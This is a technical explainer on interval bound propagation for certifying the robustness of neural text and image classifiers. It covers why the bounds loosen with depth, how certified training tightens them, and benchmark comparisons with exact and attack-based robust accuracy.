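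In the two-neuron example, the whole gap between 1 and −1 arises because interval bound propagation ignores the dependence between the neurons. Including the points between the four real inputs does not widen the gap, because the lowest margin over the square is the same as the lowest margin at its corners.

For other networks, that space can be the whole problem. Take a single word with two permitted versions, which the network represents by −1 and 1, and let the margin be

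ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.5

The margin is 0.5 for both versions, so the classifier is robust. At x = 0, however, the margin is −0.5. This is the exact minimum over the interval, and IBP's lower bound equals it, but no text corresponds to x = 0. Even an exact calculation over this interval would therefore fail to certify the example. To certify it, we would need a better starting region or a test of the two real inputs.

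Huang and colleagues tested whether large starting regions caused failures in their models. They switched to word vectors that place synonyms closer together, which shrinks the simplex. IBP could then verify up to 33.2% more examples, with the largest gain for a normally trained model and one substitution. Tighter bounds probably explain only part of the gain, because the models also became more robust under exhaustive testing.

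A further loss arises when we bound the class scores separately. The two-neuron example avoids it because we defined the margin as a single output. Suppose the network instead computes two scores from the same hidden neurons:

correct class: 2h_1 + h_2 − 3

other class: h_1

The difference is still h_1 + h_2 − 3. But the lower limit for the correct class is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0 and the upper limit for the other class is 5, so the simple final test gives −5 instead of −1. This happens because the test uses h_1 = 1 in one score and h_1 = 5 in the other. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the weights of the two scores and then applying the affine rule to the difference. This brings the limit back to −1, but it can't recover the relationship between h_1 and h_2, which was lost in the previous layer.

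### What a failed certificate means

If we change the minus sign in the two-neuron network to a plus, both hidden neurons compute ReLU(x_1 + x_2 + 3). The matrix |W| stays the same, and the centres don't change because the inputs are centred on zero. IBP therefore repeats the same calculation and again bounds the margin between −1 and 7.

This time the margin reaches the lower limit. At the corner x_1 = x_2 = −1, both neurons equal 1 and the margin is −1, so an attacker who submits that input succeeds. The original network is robust at every point of the square, but IBP gives both networks the same interval, so we can't tell from a failed certificate whether a network is robust.

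IBP is exact for the altered network because the network has no negative weights. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) explains that IBP then evaluates each layer at the lower and upper limits of its inputs. With non-decreasing activations, setting every input coordinate to its minimum minimizes every neuron at once, so IBP never combines values that can't occur together. But Mao and colleagues note that non-negative weights severely restrict what a network can represent, and classifiers normally need some negative weights to compare classes.

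In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved that for any network classifying three points, whatever its weights, there is a valid specification over those points that interval analysis can't prove.

When IBP fails to certify a text, it doesn't provide an altered version to test on the classifier. The values that give its lower bound may be impossible to produce together, as in the original two-neuron network, or they may come from a point between two words.

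## Why do interval bounds loosen as a network gets deeper?

In the two-neuron example, IBP missed one cancellation when the last layer added two neurons that depend on the same input. A deeper network has many such additions, and later layers can't undo the resulting looseness because each layer starts from the box that the previous layer produced. Mao and colleagues worked out how this looseness builds up in networks without activation functions, for which both the true range and the IBP range have simple formulas.

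### The same matrices with different absolute values

A network of this kind, called a deep linear network, multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another:

f(x) = W_L ... W_2 W_1 x

Suppose each input coordinate can move away from x by up to its entry in a list of radii ε. The product of the matrices is itself a single matrix, and the affine rule is exact for a single matrix. The smallest box that contains every output therefore has the radius

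r* = |W_L ... W_2 W_1| ε

IBP applies the rule one layer at a time, so it removes the minus signs from each matrix before multiplying:

r_IBP = |W_L| ... |W_2| |W_1| ε

Both boxes have the same centre, f(x), and differ only in their radii.

With two layers, an input can affect an output through each of the hidden neurons. Suppose there are two hidden neurons, and the routes through them contribute 5 and −4 per unit of input. Moving the input by 1 then changes the output by 1, but IBP allows for a change of 5 + 4 = 9. Each further layer of width d multiplies the number of routes by d, so more contributions can cancel.

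Propagation tightness is the ratio r*/r_IBP, which compares the width of the smallest possible output box with the width of the IBP box. It equals 1 when IBP is exact and approaches 0 as the IBP box becomes too wide. Mao and colleagues prove that, for any continuous classifier, the smallest output box decides robustness exactly if the perturbation set is a box and the network's outputs are score differences. Under these conditions, IBP fails to certify a robust example only because its box is too wide.

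For two linear layers, IBP is exact only if all the routes from any given input to any given output have the same sign, ignoring routes that contribute zero. If no weight is zero, every two-by-two block of the combined matrix W_2 W_1 must therefore have an even number of negative entries, so in a ten-by-ten matrix we could choose only 19 of the 100 signs freely. Even a network that computes the sum and the difference of two inputs breaks this rule, since its matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1).

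### Twelve layers by hand

That matrix, W, was also the hidden layer of the two-neuron network. If every layer of a deep linear network uses W, we can calculate both radii by hand. Applying W twice doubles each coordinate, because W² = 2I, where I is the identity matrix. For an even number of layers k, the combined matrix is therefore 2^(k/2) I. IBP uses the absolute values of W's entries, which are all 1, so each layer doubles the IBP radius.

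With an input radius of 1, this gives:

| Layers | True radius | IBP radius | IBP radius divided by true radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 8 | 16 | 256 | 16 |
| 12 | 64 | 4,096 | 64 |

We can also see the loss geometrically. The inputs fill a square, which the first layer turns into a diamond with its corners on the axes. IBP draws a box around the diamond, with twice the diamond's area. The second layer turns the diamond back into an upright square of radius 2. IBP applies that layer to the box instead, which gives a larger diamond, and then draws a box of radius 4 around it.

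### The wrapping effect

Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect. They encountered it when computing guaranteed ranges for the solutions of differential equations, where enclosing the solutions in a new box at every time step makes the range grow much too fast. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) described the same effect in IBP.

*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) lists wrapping separately from the dependency problem, which is the error of treating related quantities as independent. The dependency problem caused the failure in the two-neuron example. In linear layers, both terms describe the same loss of precision, because drawing a box around the diamond lets the two neurons vary independently.

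Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again*, calculated how fast the boxes grow in a network whose layers are orthogonal, meaning that they rotate or reflect the space without stretching it. For k layers of width n and an input radius of 1,

true radius ≈ √(2n/π)

IBP radius ≈ (√(2n/π))^k

The true radius doesn't depend on the number of layers, because a series of rotations and reflections is equivalent to a single rotation or reflection. With n = 500, the true radius is about 18. The IBP radius is also about 18 after one layer, but about 5,700 after three.

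Krukowski and colleagues state the theorem for any sequence of orthogonal layers, but their proof assumes each layer is chosen at random. The theorem can't hold for every sequence, because a layer that returns its input unchanged is orthogonal and doesn't widen the box. Depth loosens the bounds only when the layers mix neurons in ways that later cancel. Krukowski and colleagues' remedy, affine arithmetic, tracks the linear relationships between neurons and is exact for linear layers.

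### Random weights

Before training, a network's weights are usually random with mean zero. Mao and colleagues calculated tightness for this case, with each weight drawn independently from a normal distribution. They compared the average true radius with the average IBP radius, which isn't quite the same as averaging the tightness of individual networks.

Take two layers with d neurons between them. Each input affects each output through d routes, whose contributions are equally likely to be positive or negative. IBP adds up their sizes, so its total grows in proportion to d. The true total behaves like a random walk, in which d steps in random directions typically end only about √d steps from the start. The ratio is

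tightness(d) ≈ √(π / (2d))

For d = 500, the width of the second-to-last layer in a network often used in this research, the ratio of the tightest possible box's width to that of IBP's box is 0.056. IBP's box is therefore about 18 times too wide, and each additional random orthogonal 500-wide layer multiplies the excess by the same factor.

For L layers, Mao and colleagues prove that

tightness ≤ tightness(d_min)^⌊L/2⌋

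where d_min is the smallest inner width and ⌊L/2⌋ is L/2 rounded down. The proof groups the layers into pairs. Each pair reduces the tightness by at least the two-layer factor, and because the pairs are independent, the factors multiply. Width therefore matters much less than depth. Making the inner layer of a two-layer network four times wider halves its tightness, while at width 500 every two further layers lower the limit on tightness by a factor of 18.

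The smaller standard version of BERT has 12 layers of width 768. For these numbers, the formula gives 0.045^6, or about 9 × 10^−9, so IBP's box would be at least 100 million times too wide for a random linear network of that size. BERT differs from such a network because it has trained weights, attention layers, connections that skip layers, and several weight matrices in each layer. Jones and colleagues say certified bounds are vacuous for models like BERT, and the calculation makes that plausible but doesn't prove it.

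The limit is also generous, because it ignores cancellation between one pair of layers and the next. If all the inner layers have the same width d, we can calculate the ratio exactly. A random normal layer multiplies the length of any vector by an independent random factor, so the average true radius is a product with one factor per layer, just like the average IBP radius. Dividing one by the other gives

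tightness = tightness(d)^(L − 1)

For 12 layers of width 768, this is about 1.6 × 10^−15.

### What ReLU changes

For a given input, ReLU sets about half of the neurons in a random network to zero, which removes half of the routes. This halves IBP's total but reduces the true total only by a factor of √2, because the true total grows with the square root of the number of routes. The bounds for a wide two-layer ReLU network are therefore about √2 times tighter than for the linear one, which raises the tightness at width 500 from 0.056 to 0.079. In simulations by Mao and colleagues, tightness improved by a factor of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, close to the theoretical 1.414.

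This calculation assumes perturbations too small to switch any neuron between zero and a positive value, but it can still be a good approximation for larger ones. Mao and colleagues compared it with exact calculations for a small trained network that classifies handwritten digits. The error was at most about 0.5% for perturbations up to the size used in training and reached 2.2% at twice that size.

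The loss of tightness still compounds when a network uses ReLU. Mao and colleagues found that tightness fell exponentially with depth in untrained convolutional networks, both with and without ReLU. *Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Deep Neural Network Training* (Alsubaihi, Bibi and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern in random ReLU networks of width 500. At ten layers, IBP's intervals could be more than a million times wider than those the paper proposes. The proposed intervals are valid only on average over random weights, so they can't certify anything, and the comparison gives only a rough idea of IBP's true looseness.

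### Why smaller weights don't help

IBP's boxes can become enormous before training starts. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculated that a ReLU layer with n inputs multiplies the expected width of the intervals by

(n/2) × the average absolute weight

The factor n/2 appears because ReLU halves the expected width of each interval and the next layer adds up n of them. For a common choice of starting weights, the estimated result is √n/4, which is about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs.

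*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports how depth affects the IBP loss, the training loss computed from IBP's worst-case bounds. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the loss of an untrained seven-layer network was almost a hundred times that of a five-layer one. An 18-layer network of a different design had a loss several orders of magnitude higher than both.

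Shi and colleagues made IBP training more stable, as they intended, by initializing the weights with a smaller standard deviation, √(2π)/n. This makes the growth factor 1, so the expected width of the boxes stays constant from layer to layer, but it doesn't make the bounds any tighter.

Multiplying all the weights in one layer by 0.1 makes both the IBP radius and the true radius ten times smaller, so their ratio stays the same. In a ReLU network without biases, the margin also shrinks tenfold, so IBP certifies exactly the same examples.

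With 500 inputs per layer, Shi and colleagues' starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.005. A ReLU network needs about 0.063 to keep its neurons' values at a steady size, so with the smaller weights these values shrink by a factor of roughly 12.6 per layer while the IBP box stays the same width. Mao and colleagues found that tightness still fell exponentially with depth in networks initialized this way, even though the IBP loss improved slightly. A low IBP loss before training therefore doesn't show that the bounds are tight.

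### When looseness costs a certificate

A loose bound can still certify an example if the margin is large enough. Let m be the margin at the centre of the input box, r* the true radius of the margin, and τ its tightness. In a linear network, the classifier is robust on the box if

m > r*

and IBP certifies it if

m > r*/τ

IBP therefore misses only the robust examples whose margin is at most r*/τ. If every robust example has a larger margin, certified accuracy equals robust accuracy, however loose the bounds are.

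Suppose a text has two reachable encodings, which the network built from W represents as the points (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), and let the margin be the first output. The smallest box around the two points has centre (0.95, 0.05) and radius 0.05 in both coordinates. After k layers, for even k, the margin at the centre is 0.95 × 2^(k/2) and the IBP radius is 0.05 × 2^k.

| Layers | Lower margin of the two encodings | IBP's lower limit |
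|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 14.4 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 28.8 | −20.8 |
| 12 | 57.6 | −144 |

The margin at the centre is always 19 times the true radius, so the IBP interval can be up to 19 times its true width before IBP fails to certify the example. The interval is 16 times its true width at eight layers, which is still narrow enough, but 32 times at ten layers, which is too wide even though the classifier is just as robust relative to the size of its scores.

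### Why depth doesn't affect enumeration

Enumeration gives the correct margins, shown in the middle column, at every depth. We run the network on (1, 0) and on (0.9, 0.1) and read off the margins. Because each encoding is a single point, every neuron has one value, which passes to the next layer, so contributions that cancel in the network also cancel in the test.

Testing a single point means setting ε to zero. Both radius formulas then give zero, whatever the weights and however many layers there are. The rules for ReLU, products and softmax likewise return the ordinary value when the lower and upper limits of their inputs are equal.

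IBP is therefore also exact when a text has only one reachable encoding, as most SST-2 examples do with either set of clusters. If we ran IBP on the encoded inputs of those examples, its bounds would equal the network's real margins, even for a model as deep as BERT. When a text has several reachable encodings, the box around their vectors has a positive width that can grow from layer to layer, while enumeration remains exact.

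Each run of a deeper classifier takes longer, and the classifier may be more or less robust than a shallower one. Enumeration measures any difference in robustness directly. With IBP, certified accuracy can fall as layers are added even if robust accuracy stays the same.

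## How large is the gap when the exact answer is known, and does training close it?

We can measure IBP's shortfall directly only on models that someone has tested on every altered text. Huang and colleagues did this for three tasks, and also evaluated the same networks by attack and by IBP. The networks are shallow. Each has one convolutional layer, which applies the same weights at every position in the text, then an average over all positions and one or three more layers.

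The table gives results in per cent for each network under four kinds of training, one per column. Normal training uses the original texts, and data augmentation adds a randomly altered version of each. Adversarial training adds the version found by HotFlip, an attack that uses the network's gradients to pick damaging replacements. IBP training minimises a loss computed from the bounds. AG News is a set of news articles in four classes.

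| Task and permitted changes | Accuracy | Normal | Data augmentation | Adversarial | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, up to 3 characters | Standard | 79.8 | 79.8 | 79.0 | 74.2 |
| | Attack | 36.5 | 37.8 | 74.9 | 73.1 |
| | Exact robust | 10.3 | 13.7 | 25.8 | 73.1 |
| SST, up to 3 words | Standard | 84.8 | 85.4 | 85.0 | 81.7 |
| | Attack | 71.3 | 72.7 | 76.8 | 77.2 |
| | Exact robust | 69.8 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 76.5 |
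| AG News, up to 2 characters | Standard | 89.5 | 88.4 | 90.5 | 87.6 |
| | Attack | 75.4 | 77.5 | 85.5 | 87.1 |
| | Exact robust | 65.1 | 72.0 | 81.6 | 87.1 |

On SST characters, the adversarially trained model beats the IBP-trained one under attack, 74.9% to 73.1%, but exhaustive search puts its accuracy at 25.8%, while the IBP-trained model stays at 73.1%. Attack scores alone would therefore lead us to choose the less robust model. Adversarial training mostly taught the network to resist HotFlip, and many other typos still caused errors. Typos lowered the IBP-trained model's accuracy by only 1.1 points, or about 20 of the 1,821 test sentences.

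The advantage is much smaller for synonyms. The IBP-trained model's exact robust accuracy is 1.9 points higher than the adversarially trained model's, a difference that sampling error alone could explain, and its standard accuracy is 3.3 points lower. The attacker has far fewer options with synonyms, at most 5,136 versions of a sentence compared with 1,436,026 for characters, so HotFlip misses fewer successful attacks.

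Exact accuracy also depends on how many edits the attacker may make. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) tests this for the training method A3T, which uses altered examples to defend against some kinds of edit and bounds to defend against others. The attacker could replace up to two words with synonyms and also duplicate words. Raising the limit on duplications from one to four lowered exact accuracy by 11.4% for one version of A3T and by 17.4% for another. Every other training method lost at least 17.5%.

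### What IBP could verify, and at what cost

Huang and colleagues show IBP-verified accuracy in graphs, for attackers with one to six changes, and describe the bounds as very loose for every model that wasn't trained for IBP. IBP failed to verify most examples for such models. For the normally trained character model this hardly matters, because only 10.3% of its sentences are robust in the first place. The normally trained word model is robust on 69.8%, so if IBP verifies fewer than half of the sentences, the shortfall is about 20 points or more. (The 32-point shortfall that Abad Rocamora and colleagues found on SST-2 is of the same order.)

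For the IBP-trained models, the verified share is close to the exhaustive result. The word vectors that shrink the simplex helped the IBP-trained word model too, but slightly reduced its standard accuracy.

The difference in cost is large:

| Most versions of one text | 1 change | 2 changes | 3 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST words | 49 | 674 | 5,136 |
| SST characters | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 |
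| AG News characters | 722 | 260,282 | not feasible |

At a thousand runs per second, exhaustive search on the worst SST sentence would take 24 minutes. IBP needs only two runs, according to Huang and colleagues.

That count understates IBP's computation because it leaves out running the first layer on every corner of the simplex, which is most of the work in a network with a single convolutional layer. IBP still takes thousands of times less computation than enumeration in the worst case. It saves the most on the models we would most like to certify, since enumeration has to go through the full list only when a sentence is robust.

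### How training on the bound tightens it

To train for IBP, Huang and colleagues combine two losses:

L = κ × loss(ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) × loss(worst-case scores)

The worst-case scores use the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limit for every other class. Both terms use cross-entropy, which for two classes is log(1 + exp(−margin)), so a higher margin means a lower loss. The weight κ starts at 1, which is equivalent to normal training, and falls steadily to 0.25.

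The worst-case term is never smaller than the true worst loss over the perturbation set, so reducing it also limits the true loss. This is how training can raise exact robust accuracy from 10.3% to 73.1% without running an attack. But training can also reduce the term by changing the weights so that the bound gets tighter.

We can see this in the earlier two-neuron network with margin h_1 + h_2 − 3, where the true margin is at least 1 but IBP's lower limit is −1. If we set both weights on x_2 to zero, each hidden neuron becomes ReLU(x_1 + 3), which lies between 2 and 4, and the margin on the square is still 2x_1 + 3. IBP's lower limit rises to 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, which is exact.

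| Network | True lowest margin | IBP's limit | Ordinary loss at the centre | Worst-case loss | L at κ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With x_2 | 1 | −1 | 0.05 | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| Without x_2 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The ordinary loss is the same for both networks, so normal training does not favor either. The combined loss is a quarter as large for the network without x_2. Weights whose effects cancel add nothing to the margin but widen the box, so certified training removes them.

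Mao and colleagues prove a version of this for deep linear networks. Under conditions on how fast the true and IBP radii change with the weights, a small step that reduces the extra loss caused by the box never lowers tightness.

In our example x_2 was useless, so removing it did not reduce accuracy. Usually, though, the network needs the weights that cancel on one input to classify others. Keeping the box narrow then makes those other inputs harder to classify correctly, which is why standard accuracy falls.

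Jia and colleagues, who also train on a mix of ordinary and worst-case loss, begin with zero-width boxes around the original words and let them grow. Starting with full-sized boxes made training harder and lowered certified accuracy by 5 points. Each pass through the training data also takes two to four times as long as in normal training.

### Larger perturbation sets

Nobody can compute exact robust accuracy on the IMDB film reviews used by Jia and colleagues, because the median review has 10^31 versions. The table instead gives the range that contains it, from certified accuracy to attack accuracy. In SNLI, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the attacker may change only the second.

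| Task and network | Normal training | Data augmentation | IBP training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, average of word vectors | 0.8–9.6% | 3.5–34.6% | 68.9–70.5% |
| IMDB, convolutional | 0.1–7.9% | 0.3–35.2% | 74.2–75.0% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 0.0–6.9% | 0.0–33.0% | 63.0–64.7% |
| SNLI, sum of word vectors | 2.3–40.5% | 7.7–68.5% | 72.7–75.0% |
| SNLI, attention | 1.4–40.3% | 1.4–70.8% | 72.4–73.7% |

After IBP training, no range is wider than 2.3 points, so the exact robust accuracy of these models is known closely enough for practical purposes, even on sets too large to enumerate.

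With data augmentation, the attention model's robust accuracy is between 1.4% and 70.8%, so the model might be nearly as robust as the IBP-trained version or hardly robust at all. The upper figure comes from an attack that uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines candidate texts. This attack may be better than HotFlip, but the true figure could still be far below 70.8%.

LSTMs do worse than the other networks on IMDB. They read a text word by word and carry a memory forward, so the chain of calculations is as long as the text. Jia and colleagues suggest that looseness builds up along the chain. The final range is only 1.7 points wide, and its upper end is well below what IBP certifies for the convolutional network, so the LSTM really is less robust. If Jia and colleagues are right, the looseness mainly did harm during training. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness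 in NLP* (2022) describes certificates designed for such networks, including ARC, which covers attackers who combine several kinds of text edit.

Standard accuracy fell here too, from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network on IMDB and from 83% to 79% for the simpler SNLI model. The IBP-trained IMDB network classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, which is lower than the normally trained network's accuracy on unseen reviews. The problem is therefore that IBP training prevents the network from fitting the data closely, not that it overfits. Making this network deeper or wider didn't help.

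The attacks that still succeeded after IBP training were mostly on examples where the network was less confident to begin with. When an attack fooled the IBP-trained convolutional network, the network had been more than 70% confident in its original answer in only 14% of cases, compared with 92% for the normally trained one. Nearly all the attacks that still worked needed only a couple of word substitutions.

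### Depth and width after training

Image classifiers show more clearly how training affects the bounds, because researchers have trained many more of them. A radius of 2/255 means the attacker may change every pixel by up to two steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale.

Mao and colleagues measured the tightness of IBP for four-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255. Tightness is the width of the smallest possible output box divided by the width of the IBP box. It was 0.001 after adversarial training with PGD, an attack that follows the gradient in small steps, and 0.803 after IBP training. The IBP box was therefore about 1,000 times as wide as the smallest possible box for the PGD-trained network, and about 25% wider than the smallest possible box for the IBP-trained network. Standard accuracy was 81.2% with PGD training and 63.0% with IBP training.

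So training can undo most of the looseness. To test whether it can also offset the effect of depth, Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers at the same radius and recorded the share of training images that IBP certified. They used training images to measure how well the networks could fit the data under this loss. The certified share peaked at seven layers and then dropped, even though a deeper network should fit at least as well as a shallow one.

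In trained networks, tightness fell quickly with depth up to seven layers and then rose again, whereas in untrained networks it only falls. Training limited the size of the boxes in the deeper networks, but apparently by sacrificing so many useful weights that these networks certified fewer images.

Extra width has a milder effect. Mao and colleagues varied the width of a seven-layer network from half to 16 times the standard size, and the certified share of training images rose with each increase, but by less each time. Certified accuracy on test images rose in ten of eleven comparisons, mostly by less than half a point, with the largest gain from 60.87% to 62.03%. Mao and colleagues say it improved in every setting, but their table shows that doubling the width lowered plain IBP's result at 8/255 from 34.17% to 33.98%.

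Width helps partly because narrow layers widen boxes even when they lose no information. Suppose the images vary in only 100 independent directions, though each has thousands of pixels. A linear layer with 100 neurons can store every image exactly, and a second layer can restore it. But if the directions are chosen at random, IBP's output box is about 64 times as wide as the input box, and even the smallest possible output box is about 8 times as wide. A layer with one neuron per pixel could copy its input and leave the box unchanged.

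Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared networks with five, seven and nine layers. A wide seven-layer network achieved very strong results, but some five-layer and standard-width seven-layer networks were competitive, so the best size depends on the training method and on how much standard accuracy we are willing to lose.

### Training on smaller boxes

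Most current methods no longer train on a valid bound. SABR (Müller et al.) first runs an attack to find a damaging point in the full box. It then runs IBP on a smaller box, with λ times the original radius, placed as close to that point as possible without leaving the full box. This is ordinary IBP training at λ = 1 and adversarial training at λ = 0.

In the two-neuron network with x_2, the true margin is lowest along the edge x_1 = −1. If the attack finds a point there, SABR's lower limit is

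1 − 2λ

With λ = 0.4 the limit is 0.2, much closer to the true value of 1 than IBP's −1. Training then pushes less strongly toward removing x_2.

The limit of 0.2 is valid for the whole square only because the attack found the worst point and the small box contains it. If the attack misses that point, the true margin can be lower than SABR's limit. This is acceptable in training, since a valid method still has to certify the finished network.

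Mao and colleagues compared five training methods on the four-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255. COLT doesn't use IBP bounds, and IBP-R uses them only as a mild penalty. The certified accuracies come from stronger verifiers run after training, and the accuracies for COLT and IBP-R are from earlier papers.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.2% | 0.001 | not reported |
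| COLT | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% |
| SABR | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| IBP | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |

The method with the tightest bounds has the lowest certified accuracy. A network can't be certified on an image it misclassifies, and IBP training leaves 37% of the images misclassified before any attack. When a stronger verifier does the final check, a tightness of 0.03 is enough.

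At 8/255 the order changes. SABR certifies 31.2% of images with a tightness of 0.950, and IBP certifies 31.0% with a tightness of 0.977, ahead of IBP-R at 27.9% and COLT at 26.7%. Larger boxes leave less room for error, so tightness matters more. SABR's λ lets us adjust tightness. In a seven-layer network at 2/255, Mao and colleagues found that reducing λ from 1 raised both standard and certified accuracy until λ reached 0.4, where tightness dropped below 0.5.

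### Certified accuracy in 2026

Two other methods do well in current comparisons. MTL-IBP adds the loss on an attacked image to the IBP loss, which is weighted by α. AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, replaces the attacked image's usual label with the output of a teacher, a network of the same design already trained adversarially.

The next table lists certified accuracy for ReLU networks. CTBench is a 2025 benchmark that retrained the main methods in a single code library. The plain IBP column gives the best of the results Kaulen and colleagues list after tuning IBP's settings more thoroughly. MNIST contains handwritten digits, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and TinyImageNet contains photographs in 200 classes.

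| Images and radius | Plain IBP, retuned | Best in CTBench | Best in 2026 | Standard accuracy of the 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.00% | 93.95% | 94.00% (IBP, retuned) | 98.52% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.99% | 64.41% | 65.08% (AD-CERT) | 79.21% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.35% | 35.41% | 35.84% (AD-CERT) | 53.69% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 21.60% | 27.73% | 30.67% (MTL-IBP, retuned) | 39.75% |

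The newer methods have gained about nine points over plain IBP at the small radii, half a point at 8/255, and nothing on MNIST. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. The best result at 8/255 is 40.39% certified accuracy, from SortNet, a different kind of network whose design limits how much its output can change when its input changes.

Some of the reported progress also comes from tuning alone. On TinyImageNet, AD-CERT beat the CTBench score for MTL-IBP by 0.46 points. Kaulen and colleagues then raised MTL-IBP's score by 2.94 points with better settings.

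All these figures are probably too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with separate images for tuning. Every configuration they found this way at 2/255, and nearly every one at 8/255, did worse than one tuned on the test images.

For networks like these, *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports certified and attack accuracy instead of exact robust accuracy. For AD-CERT the two are close: 65.08% and 68.39% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.84% and 36.69% at 8/255, and 28.19% and 31.14% on TinyImageNet. Part of the remaining gap is due to limited computing time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that 2,994 of 60,000 checks on six networks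 trained with MTL-IBP were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

Comparing AD-CERT's students with their teachers shows how much accuracy the students lose in exchange for the narrow range. At 8/255, the teacher has a standard accuracy of 73.55% and withstands attacks on 41.99% of images, but the verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The student's standard accuracy is almost 20 points lower and its attack accuracy is 5 points lower, but we know its robust accuracy to within a point. The teacher's could be anywhere from nearly zero to 42%.

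## Can tighter relaxations or complete verifiers remove the gap?

IBP's box gives the range of each neuron's value, but not how those values vary together. Tighter methods keep some of that information. For example, affine arithmetic, which Krukowski and colleagues adapted to neural networks, writes each neuron's value as a constant plus multiples of shared variables, each between −1 and 1.

In the earlier two-neuron network, affine arithmetic can use the inputs x_1 and x_2 as the shared variables. The hidden neurons are then 3 + x_1 + x_2 and 3 + x_1 − x_2, so x_2 cancels in the margin and the range is exact, 1 to 5 instead of IBP's −1 to 7. The range is exact at any depth as long as no ReLU's input changes sign on the box, because the network is then a single linear function there.

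CROWN, a method from 2018, gets the same answer by bounding each neuron between two linear functions, then substituting these functions backwards from the margin to the inputs.

### Where an unstable ReLU brings the error back

A ReLU is unstable on a box if its input z can be either negative or positive there. No linear function matches it exactly, so we have to enclose it. If z lies between −2 and 2, the tightest upper line is

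ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1

which is exact at both ends but gives 1 instead of 0 at z = 0. Affine arithmetic can use the same slope and write ReLU(z) = z/2 + 1/2 + e/2, where e is a new variable between −1 and 1 that stands for the error.

Linear bounds are still tighter than intervals on a single neuron. For ReLU(z) − z with z between −1 and 1, IBP gave a range of −1 to 2. Bounding the ReLU below by z and above by (z + 1)/2 gives the true range of 0 to 1.

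The trouble starts when several unstable neurons meet. Take four hidden neurons on the same square:

h_1 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2) and h_2 = ReLU(−x_1 − x_2)

h_3 = ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and h_4 = ReLU(x_2 − x_1)

margin = 3 − (h_1 + h_2 + h_3 + h_4)

The first pair of neurons adds up to |x_1 + x_2| and the second to |x_1 − x_2|. Their total is twice the larger of |x_1| and |x_2|, which is at most 2, so the true lowest margin is 1. IBP bounds each neuron by 2, which gives a lower bound of −5 on the margin. With the upper lines, the terms in z cancel and the four constants add up to 4, which gives a lower bound of −1. This is much closer to the true value but still too low to certify robustness.

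The bound on the margin also depends on the choice of line. Krukowski and colleagues use a shallower line, with a slope of 1/4 in this example. It narrows each neuron's range from [−1, 2] to [−0.5, 2], but it adds a larger error variable, and the bound drops to −3.

### The measured gain and its price

Krukowski and colleagues tested affine arithmetic on image classifiers, at points near the boundary between two classes. They compared the width of its output range with IBP's and with the range sampled at 1,000 random points in the box, which can't be wider than the true range. On medium and large networks for handwritten digits, affine arithmetic came close to the sampled range. IBP's range for a class probability often ran from 0 to 1, even for fairly small boxes. The difference shrank when they trained the networks with IBP on larger boxes.

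They show the gain only as curves on a logarithmic scale, and they measure widths instead of certified accuracy, so we don't know how many more images affine arithmetic would certify. They give no running times for affine arithmetic and say only that it is orders of magnitude faster than doubleton arithmetic, a related method that was too slow even for their small network on CIFAR-10.

The method stores one coefficient per neuron for each input and one for each unstable ReLU before that neuron. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so if few coefficients are zero, we estimate that a linear layer takes over 3,000 times as much computation as in an ordinary forward pass, compared with about twice as much for IBP.

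### How far relaxations can go in theory

No choice of bounding lines would let the relaxation verify the four-neuron example. The smallest convex region containing the ReLU's graph on this range is a triangle, which includes the point where z = 0 and the output is 1. At x_1 = x_2 = 0, the relaxation allows all four neurons to take these values at once, which gives a margin of −1.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied how tightly convex relaxations that treat each neuron separately can verify feed-forward networks, in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They used more than 22 years of processor time to solve the tightest such relaxation exactly for ReLU networks on two image datasets. The exact solutions closed little of the gap between the bounds found by attacks and those from faster relaxations of the same kind. This barrier doesn't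 apply to methods that relax several neurons together or split the problem into cases.

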